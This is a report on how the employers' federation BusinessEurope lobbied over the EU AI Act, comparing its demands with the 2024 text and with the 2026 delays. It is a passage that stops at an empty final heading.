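# BusinessEurope's influence on the text and implementation of the EU AI Act

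## BusinessEurope, the AI Act and how lobbying influence is measured

BusinessEurope is a confederation of national employers' and industry federations that represents private companies before European Union (EU) institutions. The AI Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. BusinessEurope lobbied on the Act from the proposal onwards, and after it entered into force continued to lobby over how and when it would apply. Some of what employers asked for is now law, but this does not prove that they caused it, since governments, technology companies and other trade associations pressed for some of the same changes.

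### A federation of federations

Business federations from the six founding member states of what is now the EU set up BusinessEurope in 1958 under the French acronym UNICE, and it took its present name in 2007. BusinessEurope's *What we do* counts 42 member federations in 36 countries, some outside the EU. Members include Italy's Confindustria, Germany's BDA and Poland's Lewiatan, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *Social partners in Europe*. Companies are affiliated with BusinessEurope indirectly, through a national federation that they often join via a sectoral one. Eurofound, an EU agency that studies work and living conditions, found in 2014 that at least 3.8 million firms with over 60 million employees were affiliated in this way. That figure includes firms whether or not they have a view on AI regulation.

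Common positions come from some 60 working groups of experts nominated by the national federations. According to BusinessEurope's *Policy committees and working groups*, the experts debate a proposed EU law and agree on what it would mean for companies. BusinessEurope publishes the result as a position paper, one of about 100 a year, and its Brussels staff then try to get lawmakers to act on it. The Digital Economy Working Group handles AI, along with privacy law, cybersecurity and online platforms. Consensus among 42 federations probably favours requests that hardly any member would oppose, such as lighter paperwork, over those that would help one industry at another's expense.

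Unlike most lobbies, BusinessEurope is also a European social partner, with a recognised role in negotiating with the European Trade Union Confederation on employment and social policy. Under Article 154 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Commission must consult the social partners in two stages before it proposes a law on social policy, as Eurofound explains. Article 155 lets them negotiate agreements that the Council, where member state governments sit, can make binding. Agreements on parental leave, part-time work and fixed-term work became directives this way, according to the European Parliament.

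The AI Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *EU AI ACT & UK AI Principles Navigator*, cites Articles 16 and 114 of the treaty, which concern data protection and the internal market. The two-stage consultation therefore did not apply, even though the Act regulates recruitment software and tools for managing workers. On this law, BusinessEurope was an interest group with good contacts but no guaranteed role in the process.

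DIGITALEUROPE is a prominent technology industry association. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, had described it as a voice of "Big Tech". In its reply, DigitalEurope (2026) reported 43 national associations and 120 corporate members, with one vote each, and said that the largest technology companies are a small part of a membership that also covers manufacturing, healthcare and energy. BusinessEurope's members, by contrast, are all federations, and it works on tax, trade, energy and labour law as well as AI.

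BusinessEurope's *ASGroup* (2020) listed 68 partner companies in November 2020, five months before the Commission proposed the Act. They included Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft, as well as manufacturers such as Siemens and Bosch and the staffing firms Adecco and Randstad. The page offered partners "membership in all BusinessEurope working groups, which determine BusinessEurope positions". The partner group still exists, according to a biography of BusinessEurope's deputy director general that lists it among his responsibilities, published by EFRAG, an advisory body on company reporting. The list does not show which companies joined the digital group or what they argued there, but a partner such as Google could lobby on the Act in its own name and also help write the employers' position. This makes it harder to credit any one organisation with a change in the law.

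### How the Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official online copy of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. That covers a great deal of software. What the Act requires depends mostly on what the software is for, and the European Commission sets out four tiers:

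- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a short list of practices. One is social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse for a low score.
- **High risk.** These systems may enter the EU market only if they meet requirements on data quality, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Software that sorts job applicants' CVs is an example.
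- **Transparency risk.** Disclosure is the main duty here. People who use a chatbot must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
- **Minimal risk.** The Act adds no rules for spam filters and the like, and most AI systems in use in the EU fall into this tier.

An AI system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I (Annex II in the 2021 proposal) lists EU product safety laws, and AI used as a safety component in a product covered by those laws, such as a lift, can also be high-risk. Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk. A few words in these provisions can determine whether a company faces the full set of requirements or almost none.

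Duties also depend on a company's role. The Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, reproduces the two main definitions. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. A firm that sells CV-sorting software is therefore a provider, and a bank that uses it to screen applicants is a deployer. BusinessEurope represents both, and their interests sometimes differ because removing a duty from one may shift it to the other.

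The Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, lead the drafting at the Commission's request, as the Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From that point, under *Article 40* of the Act, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). A company without a standard to follow has to work out what "appropriate" oversight or "high-quality" data means, and bears the risk of getting it wrong.

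The Act sets separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models. All providers of these models have duties on matters such as transparency and copyright. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for risks of large-scale harm.

### Who decided, and when

| Step | Date | Who decides | Where a lobby can act |
|---|---|---|---|
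| Proposal | April 2021 | The Commission | Consultations and meetings with officials before publication |
| Council's general approach | 6 December 2022 | Member state governments | National ministries, the country that chairs the Council, working parties |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | Members of the European Parliament, in committee and then in plenary | The lead negotiators (rapporteurs) and members who table amendments |
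| Trilogue deal | 9 December 2023 | Negotiators for Parliament and Council, with the Commission taking part | The same governments and members, now behind closed doors |
| Entry into force | 1 August 2024, after the Council's final vote on 21 May | Parliament and Council, by voting on the agreed text | Little room in the text itself; attention shifts to guidelines, standards and later amendments |

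Pressure on the content of the AI Act began before the Commission proposed it. The Commission held a public consultation on AI regulation in 2020. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* records that in October of that year the heads of government asked the Commission for a clear, objective definition of high-risk systems.

The Council stage suits BusinessEurope's structure well, since every EU government already knows at least one large business federation at home. BusinessEurope also has its own contacts. The Confederation of Danish Employers' *Business message to the Danish Presidency* (2025) reports that the presidents of BusinessEurope's member federations met Denmark's business minister in May 2025, a little over a month before Denmark took over the Council presidency. Seven weeks later BusinessEurope addressed a Council working party on competitiveness, according to the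 Council of the EU's *Presentation by BusinessEurope* (2025). Both meetings came after the Act's adoption, so they are evidence of the kind of access BusinessEurope has, not of anything it achieved in 2022.

Trilogues produce the final compromises but leave the thinnest public record. Lobbying also continues once a law is in force. The Commission writes guidelines, companies send experts to the national bodies that take part in standards work, and the legislators can amend the law, as they did in 2026 with the AI omnibus.

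### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists generally use "influence" to mean a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, explains why it is hard to observe. A group can lobby officials directly, campaign to move public opinion, or try to affect who decides. A group may also have influence without doing anything, because officials worry about where companies will invest. Opponents lobby as well, so a group that seems to have lost may have prevented something worse. And a group that shaped the first draft may not need to lobby later.

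Preference attainment compares the outcome with what a group asked for. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall built such a measure from interviews with Commission officials about 70 legislative proposals, which contained 112 disputed issues. A lobbyist scores well if the outcome lies closer to the lobbyist's ideal than the starting point did:

success = |starting point − ideal| − |outcome − ideal|

The method picks up influence through any channel, including secret ones, and it works across many cases. But the result depends heavily on the starting point. As an invented example, suppose that 0 stands for no AI law and 100 for the strictest one imaginable, that employers want 20, that the Commission proposes 70 and that the final text lands at 55. The final text is 15 points closer to what employers want than the proposal was, but 15 points further away than having no law. *Measuring Lobbying Success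 Spatially* (2014) showed that assessments of success differ depending on whether they take into account the situation without a new law.

Comparing a group's published demands with the final law can also misjudge its influence. The group may publish a more extreme position than it would settle for. A simple count gives trivial and vital demands equal weight, so a group that wins only a fifth of its demands may have won all those it cared about. The most serious problem is that a demand may match the outcome by coincidence or because of somebody else's efforts.

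Process tracing addresses causation directly by reconstructing the decision step by step. Researchers examine what the group wanted, whom it met, how officials responded, what changed in the text and whether the group was satisfied. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the role of the European Round Table of Industrialists, a club of company leaders, in the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that relaunched the single market. Her evidence was the Round Table's access to key decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

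The weakness of process tracing is missing evidence. If there is no record of a conversation, a strict researcher may conclude that it had no effect. Interviews can fill some gaps, but lobbyists may exaggerate their impact, officials tend to deny that anyone swayed them, and both misremember. Researchers also have no agreed standard for how much influence counts as a lot. Dür describes an oil shipping group that blocked an EU compensation fund it had vehemently opposed. The case study still judged the group not particularly influential, because its success touched only technical questions. Dür was unconvinced, and his doubt is relevant to the AI Act because much of the money at stake in the law depends on technical questions.

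A researcher can also ask participants or expert observers who had influence. This takes little effort and covers every channel of influence at once, but it measures reputation. An association may also overstate its influence to impress its members, or understate it so that opponents do not organise against it. Dür notes that on EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complained about the other's power.

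Dür recommends combining methods, because preference attainment tends to overstate influence and process tracing tends to understate it. Combining them does not settle what to do when their results conflict.

### Four tests

For BusinessEurope and the AI Act, the methods translate into four questions to put to each demand.

1. **Did the text move towards the demand from the 2021 proposal?** This is preference attainment with the Commission's draft as the starting point. For the changes of 2025 and 2026, the Act as adopted in 2024 is the natural starting point instead. The test misses anything that employers won before April 2021. BusinessEurope's *The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act)* (2021), its position paper of that October, welcomed the risk-based approach already in the draft, and a comparison of texts cannot establish whether business had helped to put it there.

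2. **Did other powerful actors want the same?** The same paper asked for "objective and clear criteria" for high-risk uses. Heads of government had asked for nearly that a year earlier. Where large member states, the Commission or the technology companies shared a demand, BusinessEurope's separate contribution shrinks or becomes impossible to isolate.

3. **Is there a documented link?** A record of a meeting establishes access and little else. An amendment that repeats a lobby's wording is better evidence, though both may have copied a third party. An official's account of why a clause changed is better still, if something other than the official's memory supports it. Gaps in the record count only weakly against influence, above all for the trilogues.

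4. **What would probably have happened without the lobbying?** Nobody can observe this, so the answer is a judgement. It can draw on what governments wanted before the lobbying began, on practical problems that would have forced a change anyway, and on similar demands that failed. Influence may also lie in the timing or the exact wording of a change that was coming in any case.

Passing the first of these tests shows only that legislators met a demand, so calling it influence also requires evidence from the other three.

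## Demands compared with the Act adopted in 2024

Four papers record what BusinessEurope wanted while legislators negotiated the Act. BusinessEurope responded to the Commission's proposal in a position paper of October 2021. It issued a statement on 30 November 2022 (BusinessEurope, 2022), six days before governments agreed on the Council's general approach. Its *Joint industry statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act* (2023), dated 23 February, was addressed to Parliament while Parliament's negotiators were still drafting. It published *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023) on 29 November, ten days before the trilogue deal.

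On three issues, these papers are specific enough to compare with the wording of the law. BusinessEurope got much of what it wanted on the definition of an AI system, some of it on high-risk uses, and little of it on general-purpose AI.

### The definition of an AI system

The 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that generated outputs such as predictions or decisions and whose developers had used a technique on an attached list. The list included machine learning, logic-based approaches, statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, search and optimisation (Council of the European Union, 2021), some of which companies had used for decades. Software that forecast sales with a simple regression could have counted as an AI system. Most such software would have faced no new duties, but its owners would have had to check whether theirs did.

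BusinessEurope called this definition too broad. It preferred the one proposed by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that had advised the Commission. That definition covered systems that "display intelligent behaviour and take actions with some degree of autonomy". Technology companies had already made the same complaint. DIGITALEUROPE (2021) objected in August to including "basic" algorithms, and in September DOT Europe (2021), whose members included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, asked for purely statistical systems to be excluded.

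The Council's 2022 text dropped the statistical methods. It required "elements of autonomy" and covered only systems that infer how to reach their objectives through machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches. BusinessEurope praised this as "highly positive" and in line with work at the OECD, and no longer asked for the expert group's wording. The European Round Table for Industry (ERT) also welcomed the change, and its *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) argued that the definition should cover only software that is "genuinely intelligent".

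Parliament's rapporteurs, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, started from the opposite position and chose the broadest possible definition, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as high risk*. "A narrow definition would leave gaps", Tudorache said. By June 2023 Parliament had also moved to an OECD-style text with no list of techniques. Germany's main industry federation, the BDI, a member of BusinessEurope, still complained in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023) that Parliament's article would cover any computer program that produces an output, because the limits appeared only in a recital, a non-binding paragraph of the preamble.

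Article 3(1) of the Act as adopted, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate outputs, is "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. The word "infers" partly meets the BDI's objection and matches the definition that OECD governments had revised in November 2023.

The Act's definition of AI is close to the one BusinessEurope praised in 2022, though somewhat looser. The exclusion of simple rule-based software is still in the preamble. The list of statistical methods is gone, but the article does not exclude statistics as such. For example, a credit-scoring model that learned its weights from past loans still infers its outputs. Technology associations had asked for a narrower definition before BusinessEurope did, and the OECD had supplied the model for it. The papers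 show no contribution that was BusinessEurope's alone.

### Which uses count as high-risk

Under the 2021 proposal, every system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. BusinessEurope accepted that some of these uses needed rules, but wanted the law to distinguish between them by the actual risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Governments had similar doubts. Bulgaria's comments, due the day before the date on BusinessEurope's paper, focused partly on the classification criteria and Annex III. In June 2022 the incoming Czech presidency of the Council circulated a paper on some governments' concern that the list was too broad (Yusifli 2025, *Labour Rights and the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). One option in the paper was to treat fully automated decisions as high-risk in every case, but systems that advise a human as high-risk only if their output could cause serious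 harm.

The Council's general approach exempted a system if its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and so unlikely to cause significant risk. The Commission would define the term within a year of the law's entry into force, in an implementing act, a detailed rule it adopts under the supervision of national governments. BusinessEurope congratulated the Council on avoiding "blanket classification" but disliked the implementing act, because companies would have to wait for it to know whether the law covered their products. It wanted "an unequivocal way of identifying high-risk usage".

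Other business groups did not share this objection, the most distinctive of the BusinessEurope demands compared here. ERT's proposed amendment kept the implementing act, and the BDI preferred the Council's wording to the alternatives.

Parliament instead proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm". Its working text already included a risk-of-harm test on 26 January 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial Intelligence, European Parliament continues its work on high-risk AI systems*. Four weeks later, BusinessEurope and associations of carmakers, insurers, retailers and software companies signed the *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act*, which asked that Annex III include "only use-cases that are truly high-risk", a limit Parliament was already considering. But industry disliked Parliament's requirement that a provider notify the authorities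 if it considered its system harmless, which would give them three months to object.

The trilogues produced the final filter. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a presidency note of 25 September, sets out a compromise in which listed systems are high-risk by default, but a provider may decide that its own system is an exception if it meets one of three conditions. According to the note, Parliament wanted to change the conditions to give providers more freedom. Talks in early October failed, according to a second note of 17 October (Council of the European Union, 2023). Negotiators agreed on the wording later that month, according to Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023). Yusifli dates the exemptions to January 2024, but the September note contains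 early versions of three of them.

European Commission's *Article 6* gives the result. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This applies where the provider intends the system to do any one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting files into categories;
- improve the result of something a person has already done;
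- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare the ground for an assessment that Annex III covers.

The third condition was not in the September draft. Negotiators also loosened the first, which had required the task to be "of low complexity". A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions. A provider that uses the filter must write down its reasoning before selling the system, show it to the authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. Legislators revisited the registration duty in 2026.

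The law contains the criteria, as BusinessEurope had asked, but they are hardly unequivocal. According to Yusifli, a system that meets one of the four conditions must also pose no significant risk and have no material influence. The text can also be read to mean that meeting one condition is enough. The Commission was to clear up such doubts with guidelines and practical examples by 2 February 2026. It published a draft on 19 May, according to Osborne Clarke (2026). Companies therefore still had to wait for the Commission, though for guidelines rather than an implementing act.

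### Objections to the filter

Civil society groups wanted the 2021 rule back. In *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (Aszódi, 2023), a statement published on 7 September, 118 organisations argued that a company subject to the law should not decide whether the law applies to it. They blamed lobbying by "Big Tech and other industry players" and did not name BusinessEurope. Yusifli reports that human rights groups also warned that self-assessment would reward firms willing to bypass the safety requirements and lead countries to apply the rule differently.

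Parliament's legal service criticised the exemptions in a text of 13 October, which the press called a legal opinion. Parliament told Schmalenberger, who had filed an access request, that its lawyers had issued only an informal "non-paper", not a formal opinion (Schmalenberger, 2023, *The EU Parliament’s legal office opinion on high-risk classification ‘filters’*). The leading members of Parliament kept the filter anyway, according to Digital Watch's *EU’s AI Act*.

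The presidency responded to worries about self-assessment by making it traceable. Its September compromise already included the documentation and registration duties, random checks by market surveillance authorities, and fines for providers that misclassify a system to avoid the rules. These safeguards make abuse riskier, but they work mostly after the product is on sale. Parliament's notification procedure would have required providers to notify an authority of every claimed exemption at the start, so its removal was a real gain for them. Friedl and Gil Gasiola judged in *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* that late decisions in the negotiations had wasted some of the law's protective potential.

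### A CV-screening tool under the final text

Annex III covers a tool that reads job applications, scores each applicant and gives a recruiter a ranked list, because its purpose is to "analyse and filter job applications". The tool stays high-risk even if it only prepares an assessment and the recruiter checks the list carefully before making the final choice, because it profiles applicants. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including performance at work, and scoring people on how well they would do a job fits that description.

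A tool that only converts CVs into a common format does not evaluate candidates, so it could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task if the vendor documents its reasoning and registers the tool.

ERT had wanted a more permissive rule, arguing that "not all automated filtering of CVs is per se high-risk" and that adequate human involvement was enough to avoid significant risks. Under that test, the ranking tool might not have counted as high-risk. The Council's 2022 preamble was stricter, but it said only that profiling should not "typically" count as accessory, which allowed exceptions that the final text ruled out.

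General-purpose products are also a problem because a vendor may advertise the same assistant for drafting emails and for recruitment. DLA Piper (2026) interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that a broadly marketed system is presumed to have high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly excludes them in all its documentation, so excluding them only in the terms of service may not be enough.

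### What changed for employers

Recruitment and the management of workers stayed in Annex III throughout the negotiations, but their coverage was narrowed in some respects and widened in another. The 2021 text covered software for advertising vacancies, and the final one covers only targeted job advertisements. Software that allocates tasks now counts only if it does so based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Coverage of decisions about workers was widened from promotion and termination to any decision "affecting terms of work-related relationships".

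Article 26(7) also gives employers a duty that was not in the proposal. They must tell workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Parliament had wanted employers to consult the representatives first, with a view to reaching an agreement. Yusifli considers the final duty weak because its effect depends on national labour law and on how well organised the workers are, and because workers may only learn of a decision the employer has already made. Under Article 2(11), member states may keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI, and may allow collective agreements to do the same, so a company with staff in several countries may face different rules in each.

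The key messages of BusinessEurope's 2021 paper and its three later statements mention neither provision. Both provisions burden employers, but legislators did not refuse a BusinessEurope demand by adopting them.

Parliament wanted deployers of high-risk systems in general to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before use, and the BDI called for this requirement to be deleted. The final version covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and users of credit-scoring and certain insurance systems, so most private employers avoided a large duty. An ordinary manufacturer that buys the CV-ranking tool, for example, does not have to carry out an assessment.

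### The "regulatory gap" and product law

BusinessEurope's broadest demand in 2021 was that the Act should cover high-risk applications only "where a clear regulatory gap has been demonstrated". Machinery, lifts and medical devices already had to meet EU safety laws. DIGITALEUROPE said, for example, that almost all medical software could become high-risk under the proposal, although existing rules were already detailed and in places went further. Another objection, made in *Industry calls on the EU legislators to respect NLF principles* (2023), was that the proposal altered basic terms of EU product law on which manufacturers relied, such as "provider" and "placing on the market".

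Legislators added no test for a regulatory gap. Article 6(1) still classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a third-party safety assessment. The wording of these two conditions is nearly identical to that in the 2021 proposal. Parliament tried to limit the second condition to assessments "related to risks for health and safety", but the final Act does not include that limit.

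According to the September 2023 note, negotiators had provisionally agreed to a stronger form of relief, a clause from Parliament's text that would have deemed a system to meet the Act's requirements where product law already addressed them. The final Article 8(2) only lets manufacturers include the Act's testing and paperwork in procedures they already follow. Lobbying does not obviously explain why the clause was dropped. The BDI, which wanted less overlap, had "strongly" objected to Parliament's changes to Article 8 because it feared they would create more. The overlap remained until legislators returned to it in the 2026 AI omnibus.

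### General-purpose AI

The 2021 proposal contained no separate rules for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The Council added some in 2022. Providers of general-purpose systems that could be put to high-risk uses would have to meet requirements similar to those for high-risk systems, and the Commission would adapt these requirements later. BusinessEurope objected that such broad rules contradicted the risk-based approach, would cut Europe off from useful systems and might harm open-source software. It asked for an impact assessment first. ERT went further and asked legislators to delete every reference to GPAI.

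OpenAI released ChatGPT on the day of BusinessEurope's statement, and it soon became less likely that the law would leave such models out. In June 2023 Parliament proposed duties for all providers of "foundation models", its term for large models that others can adapt. Providers would have to assess risks to health, rights, the environment and democracy, and those whose models generate content would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. The BDI replied that a model's maker often cannot know how customers will use it. By October the Council presidency was exploring a separate category for "very capable" models.

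In a November 2023 paper, published while negotiators were choosing between competing versions of the text, BusinessEurope complained that the latest proposals had "emerged abruptly" with little consultation. It called the new notion of "systemic risk" problematic because the draft already used "risk", "serious risk" and "significant risk" in different senses. It argued that a company's duties should depend on how it uses AI. Not all of BusinessEurope's members backed the paper. According to a footnote, Confindustria, the Italian federation, "has not found a common position among its members" on these issues.

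Articles 51 to 55 of the final Act contain both measures BusinessEurope had opposed. Article 53 requires providers of GPAI models to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Article 51 creates the systemic-risk category, and a model is presumed to belong in it if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations, a measure of total computation. Under Article 55, providers of those models must also test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

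The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, while the adopted Act has a chapter of them. These rules are closer to what business wanted than Parliament's version was, because only providers of the most capable models have a general duty to assess and reduce risks, and open-source models below that level are exempt from some of the paperwork. Several governments and AI companies were also pressing for lighter rules at the time.

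The Act met one demand that BusinessEurope had called "essential", that each company should pass on the information the next one in the value chain needs to comply. Article 53 obliges model providers to do this for firms that build on their models. For example, a company that makes a recruitment tool on top of someone else's language model needs to know the model's limits to document its own product. But Parliament's June text already contained a duty of this kind, and BusinessEurope asked only that an obligation "remains", so it was defending an existing provision.

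The table compares each demand with the 2024 text.

| BusinessEurope's demand | Act as adopted in 2024 | Result | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower definition of AI, built on autonomy (2021, 2022) | Article 3(1): autonomy and inference, no list of techniques | Met | DIGITALEUROPE, DOT Europe, ERT, BDI, the Council |
| The expert group's own wording (2021) | OECD-style wording | Refused, but BusinessEurope had stopped asking by 2022 | Not clear |
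| No automatic high-risk status for every Annex III use (2021, 2022) | Article 6(3) filter, closed to systems that profile people | Partly met | ERT, BDI, several governments, Parliament |
| Clear criteria without a later implementing act (2022) | Four conditions in the law, with guidelines to follow | Partly met | Parliament also preferred guidelines; ERT kept the implementing act |
| High-risk rules only where there is a proven regulatory gap (2021) | No such test; overlap with product law remains | Refused | DIGITALEUROPE, ERT and BDI also wanted less overlap |
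| No broad GPAI rules (2022) | Articles 51 to 55 | Refused | ERT |
| No separate "systemic risk" category (2023) | Articles 51 and 55 | Refused | Not clear |
| Information for the next firm in the value chain (2023) | Article 53 | Met | BDI, in a limited form; Parliament |

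## Demands compared with the delays and amendments of 2025 and 2026

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but companies did not have to comply with most of it straight away. Legislators had set four start dates:

- 2 February 2025 for the banned practices and for AI literacy, a duty on companies to make sure that staff who work with AI know enough about it;
- 2 August 2025 for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models;
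- 2 August 2026 for most other rules, including the high-risk requirements for the sensitive uses in Annex III;
- 2 August 2027 for the high-risk requirements on AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I.

The August 2026 date mattered most to employers, because Annex III covers recruiting and managing workers. In July 2026 legislators postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months and the Annex I duties by 12. BusinessEurope had asked for a delay of at least 24 months for both.

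### What BusinessEurope asked for

Complaints about the timetable began before any of the AI Act's duties applied. On 17 January 2025 eight digital lobbies told the Commission that companies faced "significantly short deadlines", according to Agence Europe's *Digital lobbies believe AI Act's "overly complex" implementation risks penalising EU*. Later that month BusinessEurope published *Reducing Regulatory Burden to Restore the EU's Competitive Edge* (2025), a list of 68 proposals on EU laws from carbon tariffs to tobacco tracking.

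One entry in its digital chapter concerned the AI Act, covering radio equipment and energy companies. Governments had until July 2026 to identify critical entities, and the high-risk duties began in August, so an energy company might have a month to work out which of its systems needed certifying. BusinessEurope wanted a common EU list of critical infrastructure and "enough time" for certification, but did not ask for a general delay.

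In *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook* (2025), published on 17 July, BusinessEurope made two requests about the Act's timetable. It asked for the deadlines for the high-risk duties under Annex I and Annex III to be extended by "at least 24 months". It also asked for a "'grace period' for implementing the General Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice", a document that model providers can follow to show that they meet their duties, but did not say how long this period should last.

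BusinessEurope justified the extension by saying that the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were due in February 2026, only six months before the duties began. In the same entry, it used the argument about late technical standards, but for the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of connected products.

BusinessEurope (2026) repeated both requests word for word in its January 2026 "Omnibook", a compilation of almost 140 complaints from the previous year. By then the Commission had proposed a shorter delay. According to the introduction, the suggestions "stand as they were proposed" in 2025, so the repetition does not prove that BusinessEurope was still insisting on the full 24 months.

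Other associations had made their demands earlier. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, proposed a grace period for the GPAI code in *AI Act Simplification* (June 2025). DIGITALEUROPE published detailed recommendations the same month, and its *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) describes the association as having led industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025.

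### From refusal to proposal

The best-known request for a delay was an open letter that nearly 50 chief executives of major European companies published on 3 July 2025. They asked for "a two-year 'clock-stop'" on the GPAI and high-risk duties. The GPAI duties were a month away, and the code of practice, due in early May, was still not out. Pinsent Masons' *Call for delay to EU rules on GPAI models and 'high-risk' AI* (2025) explains that the executives wanted time to prepare, but also wanted the EU to use the pause to reconsider and simplify the rules.

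The Commission turned them down the next day, although the headline of Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* included the words "at this stage". BusinessEurope published its own request two weeks later, repeating for the high-risk duties a demand that the Commission had just refused.

The duties on general-purpose AI began on 2 August 2025 as planned, so the refusal to delay them held. The Commission could not fine model providers until August 2026, but the 2024 Act already included that one-year gap.

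The Commission changed course on high-risk systems within five months. The standards that companies were supposed to follow were late, and political support for a delay had grown. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had called for a pause in June. In September Mario Draghi, the former central banker whose 2024 report on competitiveness BusinessEurope often cites, said the EU should delay the high-risk stage until it better understood the drawbacks. The United States government was attacking EU digital regulation and threatening tariffs over it.

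On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus. According to CECE's *European Commission launches Digital Package to simplify EU digital rules*, the proposal tied the high-risk duties to the availability of support tools such as harmonised standards. Once the Commission decided that the tools were ready, companies would have six months to comply for Annex III uses and twelve for Annex I products. Without a decision, the duties would begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

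BusinessEurope welcomed the proposal the same day. In its *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), director general Markus Beyrer said that the wider digital package reflected "legitimate and long-standing demands from European business owners" and was "about democratic responsiveness, not about yielding to external pressure", presumably meaning pressure from Washington. The fuller version of the statement (BusinessEurope, 2025) singles out the flexibility on the AI Act as a positive step. Beyrer may be right, but as the head of a business federation he would have reason to say this whether or not American pressure had mattered.

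Other business groups were also pleased. SMEunited, which represents small firms, said the Commission had understood that these firms need clear rules and tools before they start on compliance, according to EUbusiness' *SMEunited commends pragmatic approach in the Digital Package to ensure SME readiness* (2025). In *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU welcomed the new timeline but thought parts of the package did not go far enough.

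### Fixed dates

Under the Commission's mechanism, a company could not know its deadline until the Commission had made its decision. CCIA Europe (2026), a technology industry lobby, argued in January that this created "considerable legal uncertainty". It asked legislators to drop the mechanism and make the Commission's two latest possible dates the fixed deadlines. DIGITALEUROPE wanted the timetable settled first so that legislators could examine, without "artificial time pressure", whether the Act worked in practice.

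Parliament and the Council also preferred fixed dates. Parliament adopted its amendments on 26 March 2026, according to a note in the European Parliament's final position (2026). Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that observers expected a deal in late April, but a disagreement over Annex I delayed it. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, according to a timeline by SAIG. Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June.

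The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, was signed on 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the Annex III duties would have begun.

| Duties | Original start | BusinessEurope's request | Final start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2028 or later | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
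| High-risk AI in Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2029 or later | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | A grace period for the code, of no stated length | 2 August 2025 | None |

BusinessEurope got at most two-thirds of the delay it wanted for Annex III and at most half for Annex I, measured from the deadlines in the 2024 Act. The final dates are the ones the Commission had proposed as the latest possible, which CCIA Europe had called appropriate. Parliament and the Council did not extend either delay toward 24 months.

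The postponement helps some companies more than the table shows. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. According to the preamble to the omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it, unchanged, in 2029. The 2024 Act already contained this exemption, with a cut-off of August 2026, so the omnibus extends it to products first sold in the following 16 months. Software changes often, which may limit the benefit in practice. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

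### Did missing standards make the delay unavoidable?

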